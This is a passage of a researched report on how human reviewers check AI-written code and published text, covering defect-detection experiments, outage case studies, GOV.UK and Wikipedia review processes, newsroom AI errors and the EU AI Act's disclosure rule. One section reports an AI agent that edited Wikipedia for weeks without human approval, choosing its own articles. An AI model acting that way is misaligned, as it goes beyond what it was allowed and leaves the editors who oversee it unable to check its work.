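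Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a usable result, or 39%. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low figure, since in 65 cases people did more than run the required checks. But often the extra work could not have exposed the defect, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that revealed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. The other two fixes came about in other ways.

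One task asked for code to add up a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would have been reasonable, but the code would have passed. A participant could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance came to zero.

People rarely knew they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where the defect remained, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

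After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the last three. More of their checks were relevant in the second round, and they were better at recognising what the checks showed, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. One participant also said that seeing the first-round results had made them suspect a trap.

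A visible failure may have a similar effect, but perhaps only briefly. When a hidden defect came straight after a task that had failed its checks, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

The 39% is not a general estimate of the share of defects that code reviewers catch. The tasks were single functions, and some of the planted defects were much harder to find than others. Participants fixed 8% in one task and 75% in another. They had also set the agent's tasks themselves, whereas a second reviewer has no prior involvement with the code. On the other hand, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which probably made participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

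None of the three recent experiments showed reviewers an agent's own mistakes in a large codebase they already knew, which is the situation most teams care about. Khojah and colleagues didn't measure detection, and Singh and colleagues tested single revisions rather than whole pull requests.

Labelling code as AI-written is one possible remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Singh and colleagues found no clear effect of the label on what developers accepted. In an earlier laboratory study, Tang and colleagues (2024; also summarised by Rahman, Alam and colleagues) found that, among 28 participants, those who knew a language model had written the code did more to validate it and performed better in some respects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that labels may also lose their effect once they are everywhere. Most pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied would have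 carried such a label.

### Checklists, focused review and evidence from running the code

Better evidence supports asking reviewers to look for one class of fault. *Less Is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which 150 people reviewed code containing a security vulnerability. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it, by the researchers' estimate. A security checklist, even one tailored to the change, brought no significant further improvement.

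Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which participants saw an existing review comment that pointed out one bug. The comment did not make them overlook bugs of other types, and it reminded them of a kind they might not normally look for. This is a small piece of evidence that people can look for one kind of fault without missing others. However, a comment is a weaker prompt than an instruction, so a team that asks for a security review should still have somebody check whether the program does what it should.

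These experiments used code written by people, so the results may not carry over to code written by agents. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares almost 800,000 pairs of human-written and AI-generated functions and recommends looking for missing input validation, unused parameters, leftover debugging code and insecure default settings. Automated tools can find many unused parameters, so it makes sense for reviewers to focus on validation and on settings whose safety depends on how the program is used.

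Reviewers could also make their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendation when they had to make their own decision first. A code reviewer could read the original request and write down two or three cases that must work before opening the description or the diff. For the shop, one case might be that a renamed product shows its new name straight away. I don't think this needs more than a couple of minutes, but none of the studies above tested it on code review.

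The reviewer can also run those cases. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues report that 55% of the practitioners they surveyed considered their own reasoning through critical cases enough evidence to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. Respondents put less weight on test coverage for AI-written code and gave more priority to inspecting the tests and running the code themselves. These are self-reports, but the priorities fit what happened in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where one participant recalled that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

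"All tests pass" is not enough evidence that somebody has run the change. A useful record gives the input, the result the requirement calls for, and the result the program produced. The reviewer still has to compare the results with the requirement. In five of the 35 cases where participants in the experiment produced evidence of a defect, they looked at it and didn't realise anything was wrong.

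## Software effects that lie outside the changed lines

In most experiments on code review, the planted defects are in code shown to the participants. But a change can also affect code, data and machines that don't appear in the diff.

### Six kinds of effect

Most code has callers, which are other parts of the software that use it and may rely on its current behavior. Suppose an agent changes the online shop's price function to return prices without tax, because a new invoice page needs them that way. The function and the invoice page both work. The shopping basket, in a file the agent did not touch, still treats the price as including tax, so customers pay too little. The reviewer has to search for other uses of the function to discover this, and the search will miss the basket if its code is in a different repository.

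The same thing can happen when one program writes data that another reads. If the shop's nightly order file switches from day-first to month-first dates, the warehouse's software may read 4 March as 3 April. Both are valid dates, so the software doesn't crash, and the parcel leaves a month late.

Other components also have limits and settings. An agent might raise the maximum length of a product name from 80 characters to 200 in both the entry form and the database, without knowing that the shop's payment provider rejects orders with names longer than 127. Azure Front Door, Microsoft's content delivery service, had a broadly similar failure in October 2025. According to ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained*, a configuration change left many of Front Door's servers unable to load properly, and a software bug disabled the check that should have blocked the change.

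Some faults appear only under load or when another system is failing. If the cached copy of a product page has expired, one visitor opening the page sends the database one request, but a thousand visitors opening it in the same second during a sale may send a thousand. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) describe a related case in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. In December 2024, Devin added a call to an outside service without a time limit. The call works while the service answers, but the program may wait indefinitely if the service stops responding. The line was still in the project when the researchers checked.

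Two changes that are each correct can also fail together. One agent might let the shop cache prices for an hour, which is fine while prices change once a day. Another might add flash sales that last 30 minutes. Some customers would then see the full price throughout a sale. A merge queue would catch this only if a test covers a sale with cached prices.

Finally, the agent may leave out a necessary change. In librealsense, a library for Intel's depth cameras, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. Automated checkers can find that sort of omission. An omission is harder to detect when an agent adds a "partly refunded" status to the shop's orders and updates the order page but not the monthly sales report. The report's code is still valid, so a general-purpose checker finds no error even though the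 totals are wrong.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions triggered what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019. Many of its customers' sites showed visitors an error page for about three hours.

Cloudflare's database users could already read some underlying tables, but these did not appear when users listed the database's tables and columns. At 11:05 UTC, engineers made the access explicit, so the list began to include those tables and became more accurate. The engineers wanted the database to apply limits and access rights to each user separately, so that one user's bad query would be less likely to affect others.

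Another program relied on the old list. Every five minutes, it retrieved the column names of a table and used them to build a "feature file", which contains the traits that a machine-learning model uses to predict whether a visitor is a bot. The query specified the table's name but not its database, so after the permissions change it also returned columns from the underlying tables, and the feature file filled up with duplicates.

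Cloudflare distributed the file to every machine in its network. The bot-detection software on those machines normally used about 60 features and reserved memory in advance for at most 200. The new file had more than 200. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference.) The code that checked the limit did not handle the resulting error, so the program crashed and visitors got error pages.

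Customers' sites on an older version of the software stayed up, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Sites that used the score to block bots therefore blocked real people.

Engineers were updating the database one part at a time, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made the engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page also went down, by coincidence. The gradual update did little to limit the damage because each bad file went to the whole network. Engineers restored an earlier version of the file by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06.

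A reviewer of the permissions change could have seen that users would get a longer list of tables, but the permissions had no obvious connection to bot detection. To foresee the outage, the reviewer would have had to ask which programs used the list, find the query and notice that it didn't specify a database. Whoever reviewed the query could have noticed this omission earlier, although the query gave the right answer at the time. A reviewer of the bot-detection software could have asked what would happen if a file contained 201 features. Each of these questions is reasonable, but a reviewer who asked only one would have seen only part of how the failure could happen.

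Cloudflare responded with plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network. Neither measure depends on a reviewer spotting a bad file in advance.

### Microsoft, November 2026

A year later, many users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. A fix to gateway servers, which receive users' connections and pass them on to services such as email, caused the fault. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, Microsoft began releasing the fix in July 2026, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without problems.

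The fix caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and contention occurs when many tasks wait for the same lock. Suppose each request needs the lock for a thousandth of a second. The server can then handle at most 1,000 requests a second, however many processor cores it has. An older machine that can handle only 800 for other reasons never reaches this limit, but a newer, larger one may receive 2,000, and its queue then grows by 1,000 requests every second.

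Microsoft did test the fix. Bloomberg's Day reports in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* that the company tests network changes in its labs and on small parts of its network before releasing them widely. The lab tests concentrated on older, weaker machines because Microsoft expected these to struggle first, but the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores. The simulated traffic also differed from what the servers later received.

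In its final report, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: reduced capacity, a shift of traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service) onto the same gateway, and the daily peak in North America. Microsoft considers this combination within normal operating limits. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which Microsoft attributed first, in a preliminary account, to an unrelated issue the day before and then, in the final report, to planned maintenance.

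When servers in the gateway began to fail, Microsoft's systems moved their users to the ones still working. This normally keeps the service running, but this time it overloaded those servers too. With 14% of servers missing, each of the others has to carry about 16% more traffic. With half missing, the load doubles, and with 80% missing, it is five times the usual level. A separate fault disabled the barriers that should have kept the failure in one part of the gateway, and more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in less than two hours.

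The times below come from El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 01:07 | Teams traffic moves to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online |
| 12 November, 16:20 | The outage begins |
| 12 November, 19:20 | Microsoft concludes that the problem is missing servers rather than a surge in traffic |
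| 13 November, 07:20 | Engineers reverse the July change on some of the servers |
| 13 November, 16:10 | Exchange Online and the services that depend on it are available again |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

The repair took longer because the faulty change was months old. According to iTnews, Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a recent release could not quickly reverse it, so engineers had to build a new update. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, applied the update, restarted it again and returned it to service.

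Outsiders can't read the July fix, so it's hard to know how visible the lock was in the diff. A reviewer who recognised that many requests would share a lock could have asked whether anyone had tested the fix on the machines with the most cores, and Microsoft could have answered that in July. But the reviewer could not have known which traffic would move in November or how many servers would be out of service that day. Even during the outage, engineers took about 15 hours to start reversing the change. Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage*, citing Reuters, describes more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats, with diagnostic information scattered among several internal systems.

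Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to make its failure zones smaller, divide the gateway's capacity and change how Teams traffic responds to failures. These changes should limit the damage from the next hidden fault even if reviewers and tests miss it.

The Cloudflare and Microsoft outages are evidence that experienced companies already miss effects of this kind, and there will be more opportunities to miss them if agents multiply the number of changes. Neither outage is evidence against AI-written code. Cloudflare does not mention AI-written code in its account. Microsoft said its outage was "not related to cyber or AI", as IBTimes Australia reports, and El Cronista, summarizing the final report, also says the company ruled out the use of AI tools. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read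 It*, uses the November outages to warn about unreviewed AI code, but concedes that nobody has traced any of them to it and that Amazon denied AI-written code had caused its own outages in March.

### A bug that passed several reviews at Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude Code keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can use it in later steps. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change to make sessions cheaper to resume. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete old reasoning once. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, and users complained that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive.

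Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the change that caused the bug passed multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and everyday use by its own staff. The bug involved Claude Code, the model's reasoning feature and the interface through which Claude Code calls the model. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

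Anthropic later ran its automated reviewing tool on the pull requests that caused the bug. With access to the other repositories needed to understand the change, the tool found the bug using Opus 4.7, but not using the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic now plans to let the tool read additional repositories. That seems sensible, but the test covered only one bug, which the company already knew about. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 would have missed the bug without the extra code, or how many false alarms the tool raised.

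The same account describes an instruction that, together with other changes to the instructions, made the model worse at coding. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more, and to write even less between steps. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. A reviewer could read the whole change in a few seconds but would still have to run those broader tests to find the problem. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

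Anthropic does not say whether people or agents wrote these changes, so researchers can't use them to determine whether agents make this kind of mistake more often. To find out, researchers need to follow changes they know came from agents.

### Fixes that follow an agent's change

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took 6,774 merged agent pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars in the AIDev dataset and looked for later pull requests that repaired the agents' work. They did the same for 5,044 merged human pull requests.

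A later pull request counted as a candidate fix if it was merged within 30 days, was labelled a fix in the dataset, and edited at least one of the same files, excluding frequently changed files such as changelogs. Two researchers labelled 50 candidate pairs by hand according to whether the second pull request directly fixed the first, and they agreed on 45. A language model classified the remaining 4,716 pairs. In a sample checked by one researcher, 54 of the 60 pairs the model had classified as direct fixes were correct.

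| Merged over the same period | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by a candidate fix | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a verified fix | 3.7% | 2.3% |

When changes were compared only within the same project, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's. This estimate is uncertain (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39) and does not adjust for the size of the change or the type of task. The agents' pull requests date from July 2025 or earlier.

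Over the longer period available only for agents, 22.9% of 4,505 pull requests had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. Counting every later fix to the same file would therefore have made the problem look about five times as common.

The method is poorly suited to finding effects outside the changed files. If an agent changes the shop's price function and somebody later repairs the basket in another file, the method doesn't count the repair. It also wouldn't count a repair to a fault that stays hidden for three months, as Microsoft's did, because it covers only fixes made within 30 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and treat their rates as minimums. Half of the fixes they found came in the first week, so a team that watches a change closely for a few days should catch many of the more obvious faults.

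The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the verified fixes to agents' changes, and people opened 27.4%. A person may still have found the fault and asked the agent to repair it, so we can't tell from these figures how often agents noticed their own mistakes. Either way, a reviewer often has to judge a repair written by the agent that made the mistake. The reviewer should ask what the original change affected, because the repair may fix only the reported symptom.

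At the time of merging, little in the record indicated which changes would need a fix. The clearest sign was the number of commits. Within a project, after adjusting for the number of files, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a verified fix. An agent that needed many attempts may have had a difficult task or misunderstood it, and in either case the reviewer has good reason to look beyond the final diff.

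### How long issues survive

Many faults never get fixed. Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits in 6,299 public projects. Each commit carried a recorded sign that GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had helped write it. They ran automated checkers on the modified files before and after each commit, counted the new issues on the changed lines, and looked for the same issues in the latest version of the project.

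The checkers found 484,366 new issues in 27,677 commits (9.1% of all commits), an average of about 17.5 per affected commit. Most issues (89.3%) were "code smells", such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error. These make software harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, and 4.7% were possible security problems.

Of the 464,900 issues that the researchers could track, 22.7% were still present. The share did not fall steadily with age:

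| Time since the commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

If projects removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. The figures suggest that developers remove many issues early and leave most of the rest. But each row covers different commits, perhaps from different projects and tools, so the table doesn't track one group of issues over time. An issue also counts as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, so the other 77% were not all deliberate repairs.

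Two researchers checked 99 issues by hand. About 86% were real, and the tracking was correct for about 85%. A bigger limitation is the lack of human-written code for comparison, because developers often use AI without leaving a record. Earlier research found that code smells in human-written software can also last a long time. The 22.7% figure is therefore the share of issues that remain after AI-assisted commits, but it doesn't show that issues last longer in AI-written code than in other code.

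Commits by the agents and assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 versus 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

Like the study of follow-up fixes, this one mostly leaves out distant effects. The researchers counted an issue only if it was on a line that the commit had changed, so they would have missed a broken caller in another file. Undefined variables accounted for 23,856 of the 28,931 correctness issues they found. A checker can flag these before anyone reviews the change, so no person should have to search for them. In the web-scraping project Firecrawl, for example, Devin passed on a variable called `cache` that did not exist in that part of the code, which made the program fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer took 42 days to fix the error.

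## How machine-written web content is checked before publication

If an online shop's returns page states the wrong number of days, a person who knows what to look for has to catch the error. An automated checker can't detect it, although it can find an undefined variable in a program.

### What a copy-edit does not cover

Copy-editing deals mainly with spelling, grammar and house style. Language models make few mistakes of that kind, so a machine-written page can look finished before anyone has checked its claims. Automation bias makes it more tempting to approve the page after a quick read.

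A language model can produce a reference to a book or article that doesn't exist, with a plausible title and a real author's name. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how staff at Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, spot-checked newcomers' citations in 2025 to make sure they were real. A real source may still not support the sentence that cites it, so the editor has to open the source and find the passage as well as look up the title.

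To check facts, names and prices, an editor needs a record that somebody keeps up to date. For the shop's returns page, that record is the written returns policy, and for a price it is the shop's price list. A web search is a weaker check because it may turn up other pages with the same mistake, including copies of the shop's own page.

Fluent text can also be illegal to publish. If an agent changes "contains vitamin C" to "prevents colds" on the page for a food supplement, the shop is now making a health claim, which many countries restrict. The editor has to notice that the meaning has changed and ask someone who knows the law whether the shop may say it.

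Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. If a shortened returns page no longer says that the shop pays the postage on faulty goods, every remaining sentence may still be true. A line-by-line comparison with the old page shows the deletion, but a new page has no earlier version, so the editor needs a list of what it must include, preferably written before they read the draft.

One person can rarely do all of this well, because it requires both clear English and knowledge of the returns policy. On its website, GOV.UK, the British government divides the work between writers and subject experts.

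### GOV.UK's second reader and fact check

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, calls its second-person check "2i", short for "second pair of eyes". *Editorial reviews and mainstream content* (2013), a post on a government blog, describes a reviewer who sees every piece of "mainstream" content, meaning pages for citizens and businesses, before it goes live. The Government Digital Service's *How content requests from government get published* (2017) introduces a fuller version of the process:

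1. A government department asks for a change, and a content designer at GDS drafts it.
2. An experienced content designer who has not worked on the draft reviews it.
3. If the facts need checking, GDS sends the draft to the department. A publisher there passes it to subject experts, and GDS receives their collected comments.
4. The GDS team lead reviews the comments. If any facts have to change, a content designer corrects the draft and sends it for another internal review.
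5. GDS publishes the page and marks the department's request as resolved.

The internal review is required, but the fact check in step 3 is optional. Government Digital Service (GDS) guidance tells the experts who check facts to say exactly where an error is. GDS then makes sure that their comments address only the factual accuracy of the changed content, not its writing style. GDS won't paste in a department's wording, even if the department has signed it off, because the content team is responsible for making the page understandable.

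This arrangement lets each person judge what they know about, and somebody reads the page again after a factual correction. But if a content designer changes the meaning of an expert's correction while rewording it, the next reader is another content designer rather than the expert.

GDS designed these steps for human writers. Its rule is that experts comment only on changed content, but an agent asked to update one figure may rephrase the whole page, leaving the expert far more to check than the department requested. The second reader's first task on the 2013 list is to check that the update matches the request, which would catch the extra changes early. *What to check before you publish* (2014), an early checklist for second readers, starts with whether the content should be on GOV.UK at all, which matters when a new page takes almost no effort to produce.

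Departments publish news articles, detailed guides, consultations and some other content themselves. The current guidance, *Send standard content types for review*, tells the writer to preview the page and add an internal note saying who requested the change and why. Only people with access to the publishing system can see the note. The writer then selects "Submit for 2nd eyes" and can send a colleague a link to the draft. If an agent wrote the draft, the note could also name the person who set the task, so that the second reader would know who to ask.

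*Review standard content types* gives the second reader a checklist that includes keeping titles under 65 characters and writing summaries in full sentences. A language model can easily meet both requirements, so a reviewer who concentrates on points like these will add little to a machine-written draft.

The Department for Education tells its staff to do the second reading, called the 2i check, on the final version in context. A reviewer who approves a paragraph in a separate document could miss that it appears under the wrong heading on the published page.

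### Wikipedia's rules for bots and language models

Wikipedia does most of its checking after publication. Most edits by people appear immediately, the page history records each edit and the account that made it, and other editors can undo the change. Checking after publication works less well for bots, because a bot can change thousands of pages before anyone has read the first one.

English Wikipedia requires approval before a bot starts work. The bot's operator files a public request describing the task, and experienced volunteers discuss it, usually ask for a short trial, and then approve or refuse it. They approve the task as a whole, so an approved bot can make individual edits without a person reading them first. This works well for repetitive jobs such as repairing links in a standard way, but much less well for an agent that chooses its own subjects, because the volunteers can't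 tell from a short trial what it will write about later.

404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that an agent called TomWikiAssist wrote articles on subjects including Constitutional AI, a method for training language models, before editors banned it. According to the agent's own blog, cited by Gizmodo, its owner told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and had been making changes without human approval for weeks.

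The blog also claimed that the edits were accurate and cited sources. Even if that is true, Wikipedia's editors could not have known it without checking each edit. The approval rule did not prevent the edits, but it gave editors grounds to stop the agent without first proving particular sentences wrong.

Wikipedia has separate rules for people who use language models through their own accounts. Under a guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), editors should not use the models to generate new articles from scratch, but they could still use them to rewrite existing ones. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026 editors adopted a rule against using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions. Reports about language models had been overwhelming the volunteers.

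Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change. The rule still lets people ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing and use some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. The person who asked for the suggestions can do this review, so the exception doesn't guarantee a second reader.

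Wikipedia editors can't enforce the ban on AI-generated articles by style alone. According to heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, the guideline includes a warning that some people naturally write like a language model. Before rejecting anything, editors are supposed to check whether the text follows Wikipedia's core content policies and look at the author's recent edits. In practice, they have to open the sources, which takes far longer than generating the text did.

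### Human oversight at Politico

News organisations usually have an editor read a story before it appears. At the American news company Politico, a contract that union members ratified in 2024 extends this principle to AI. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), any AI used in newsgathering must follow Politico's ethical standards and include human oversight. Politico must also give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs.

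As the union summarizes it, the clause doesn't specify who must approve each item or what record that person should keep. The union can enforce the clause by filing a grievance and, if that fails, going to arbitration, where an outside arbitrator decides whether the company broke the contract. This process can end a bad practice, but it is far too slow to keep a faulty page from being published.

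The union filed grievances over two products in August 2024. One of them, "Live Summaries", used AI to cover that summer's Democratic National Convention and later the vice-presidential debate. Politico put the summaries near the top of its homepage without human editing and outside its normal content system. The arbitrator found that they contained factual errors and lacked context, and that Politico did not correct them.

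The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, wrote reports of about 500 words for paying subscribers. No editor reviewed these reports, which had headlines and cited articles by Politico's journalists. According to a syndicated report by TokenRing (2025), the union said that the tool's output included made-up lobbying causes for a nonexistent "Basket Weavers Guild" and described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling that the US Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law.

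TokenRing also describes Politico's defence that the report tool fell outside the newsroom's responsibilities and the contract because engineering teams had built it. That account suggests how each group could have left the checking to the other. The engineers used articles that editors had already checked, and could have assumed that reports based on them needed no further editing. The newsroom's editors had no draft to approve. But a report based on checked articles can still be wrong, because software can combine correct articles into a false statement or treat an old article as current.

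The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He wrote that if the baseline is accuracy and accountability, AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". That sentence needs careful reading because he was interpreting one contract, and the public account of his findings comes mostly from the side that won. Neither product had an editor, so the case is good evidence that unedited summaries contained errors but very little evidence about machine drafts that an editor has properly checked.

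Politico and the union then spent months negotiating a remedy. In 2026, the NewsGuild announced in *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* that Politico would close the report tool and not bring back Live Summaries.

### The Chicago Sun-Times book list

At Politico, machine-written text bypassed the company's own editors. In May 2025, a list of invented books passed through two companies and reached readers of two newspapers.

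The list of recommended books appeared in "Heat Index", a summer supplement to the *Chicago Sun-Times* of 18 May. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also distributed the supplement, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). More than half of the books did not exist. The first was "Tidewater Dreams", which the list attributed to the real novelist Isabel Allende.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, supplied the text and used AI to produce part of it. He worked for King Features, a unit of the publisher Hearst that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. The *Sun-Times* bought and printed the supplement.

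Buscaglia was the first person who could have caught the error, and he took responsibility. He told NPR that the paper trusted the content it bought to be accurate (*How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*). Looking up each title in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes.

King Features said afterwards that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*. The policy relied on writers to follow it. If anyone at King Features edited the list, they did not discover that most of the books didn't exist. The company fired Buscaglia.

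In 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, Victor Lim of Chicago Public Media, which owns the paper, said that nobody there had reviewed the supplement. It had never been the company's practice to review King Features supplements, because they came from a newspaper publisher. "We falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process for this," Lim said.

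So the *Sun-Times* relied on its supplier to edit the text, and the writer had broken the supplier's rule. Readers could reasonably assume that the newspaper had checked a section sold under its name. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* quotes Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, as saying that it was unacceptable not to have told readers that the section came from outside the newsroom.

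NPR (2025) also reported that a fifth of the paper's staff had accepted buyouts, announced two months earlier. By Lim's account, the paper had not reviewed these supplements before those cuts either, so a larger staff would have helped only if someone had been assigned to review them.

Lim said the company was changing its policy to require internal editorial oversight of such content. This addresses the right problem if the editors check the substance. An editor checking only punctuation could have read the whole "Heat Index" list without noticing anything wrong. A buyer of such content could also ask its supplier who checked the facts and how, then check a few itself. Looking up even three or four of the titles on the list would probably have exposed the problem.

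### The EU's exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It also does not apply where the law authorises the use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

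The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body, published guidelines on 20 July explaining how it interprets the article. According to an accompanying notice (European Commission, 2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By November, the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) page listed them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages. The duty comes from the Act, so the wait for translations did not delay it. Under a recent amendment, existing AI systems have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but publishers get no extension for Article 50(4).

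The duty covers only some machine-written web content. It applies to an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, or to a storm warning on a weather service's social media profile. It doesn't apply to novels, internal company messages or ordinary product descriptions. The Commission does consider product descriptions covered if they include claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. An agent that adds "prevents colds" to a shop's page could therefore make the duty apply to that page, and also raise a question of advertising law.

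If Politico had published Live Summaries in the EU under these rules, it would almost certainly have had to label them. It is less clear whether the subscriber reports would have needed labels. The guidelines exclude a chatbot's news summary if only the person who asked for it can see it, and the same reasoning may cover a report written for one subscriber. Article 50(4) might therefore not require a label on an unreviewed report about politics, even one with glaring errors.

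According to the guidelines, human review means that people with relevant knowledge deliberately examine the substance of the text. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body can approve, change or reject the text for reasons of substance, and does so in practice. The Commission gives examples on both sides:

| Text and how the publisher checked it | Exempt from disclosure? |
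|---|---|
| AI summary of a newspaper article, under the editor-in-chief's control | Yes |
| AI-supported translation of a human-written article, reviewed by a person | Yes |
| AI-generated public safety warning, approved by a public official | Yes |
| AI-generated articles that another AI edits and a person checks only for grammar | No |
| Self-published AI-generated book on climate change, with no competent reviewer | No |

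In each exempt case, a person, role or organisation also has to hold editorial responsibility. The publisher should make their identity and contact details easy to find, for example in the website's terms and conditions.

By this standard, a second reader who checked only titles and plain English would not satisfy the exemption, but GOV.UK's second reading and fact check together probably would. GOV.UK is British, so the comparison is only an illustration. The *Sun-Times* could not have relied on its supplier's supposed editorial process, since under the guidelines even a written policy is not enough if nobody examines the text. The duty also falls on whoever uses the AI system, which would have complicated the newspaper's position, because a paper that buys text may not know that the writer used one.

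If AI makes a substantive change after an editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. GitHub's optional setting that cancels an approval when the diff changes works on a similar principle. A publisher whose content agent automatically shortens or updates approved articles must therefore either label the new version or have a person review it.

The final code of practice, which the European Commission (2026) published on 10 June, describes the records organisations should keep. Signing it is voluntary. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports in *EU AI Act* (2026) that the Commission and the AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Media companies already subject to editorial standards can use their existing procedures. Other signatories that rely on the exemption need a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of the responsible person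 or organisation. The policy must also outline the procedures and staff they use to review text before publication.

The code does not require a record of each review, which spares small publishers a lot of paperwork. The documentation it calls for is mostly a policy, but a policy alone doesn't count as review. If an authority questions an article, the policy can show that the publisher had an editor, but not that the editor read that article.

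Organisations that don't sign the code must show that they comply in some other way, and the Commission expects them to face more requests for information. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

A publisher that labels text as AI-generated doesn't have to settle what counts as review. The code says the label is there to tell readers where the text came from, not whether to trust it. Article 50(4) doesn't require anyone to check the facts, so a book list with invented titles and a clear "AI" label at the top could fully meet the Article 50(4) duty.

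Publishers that rely on human review would be wise to keep more detailed records than the code specifies. A useful entry would identify the version the editor approved, the editor's name and the sources used to check the facts. For the shop's returns page, that could be one line recording that the customer service manager compared "30 days" with the current policy on a given date. If an agent later changes the page, the shop can still see which version the manager approved.

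## How one content edit affects the rest of a website

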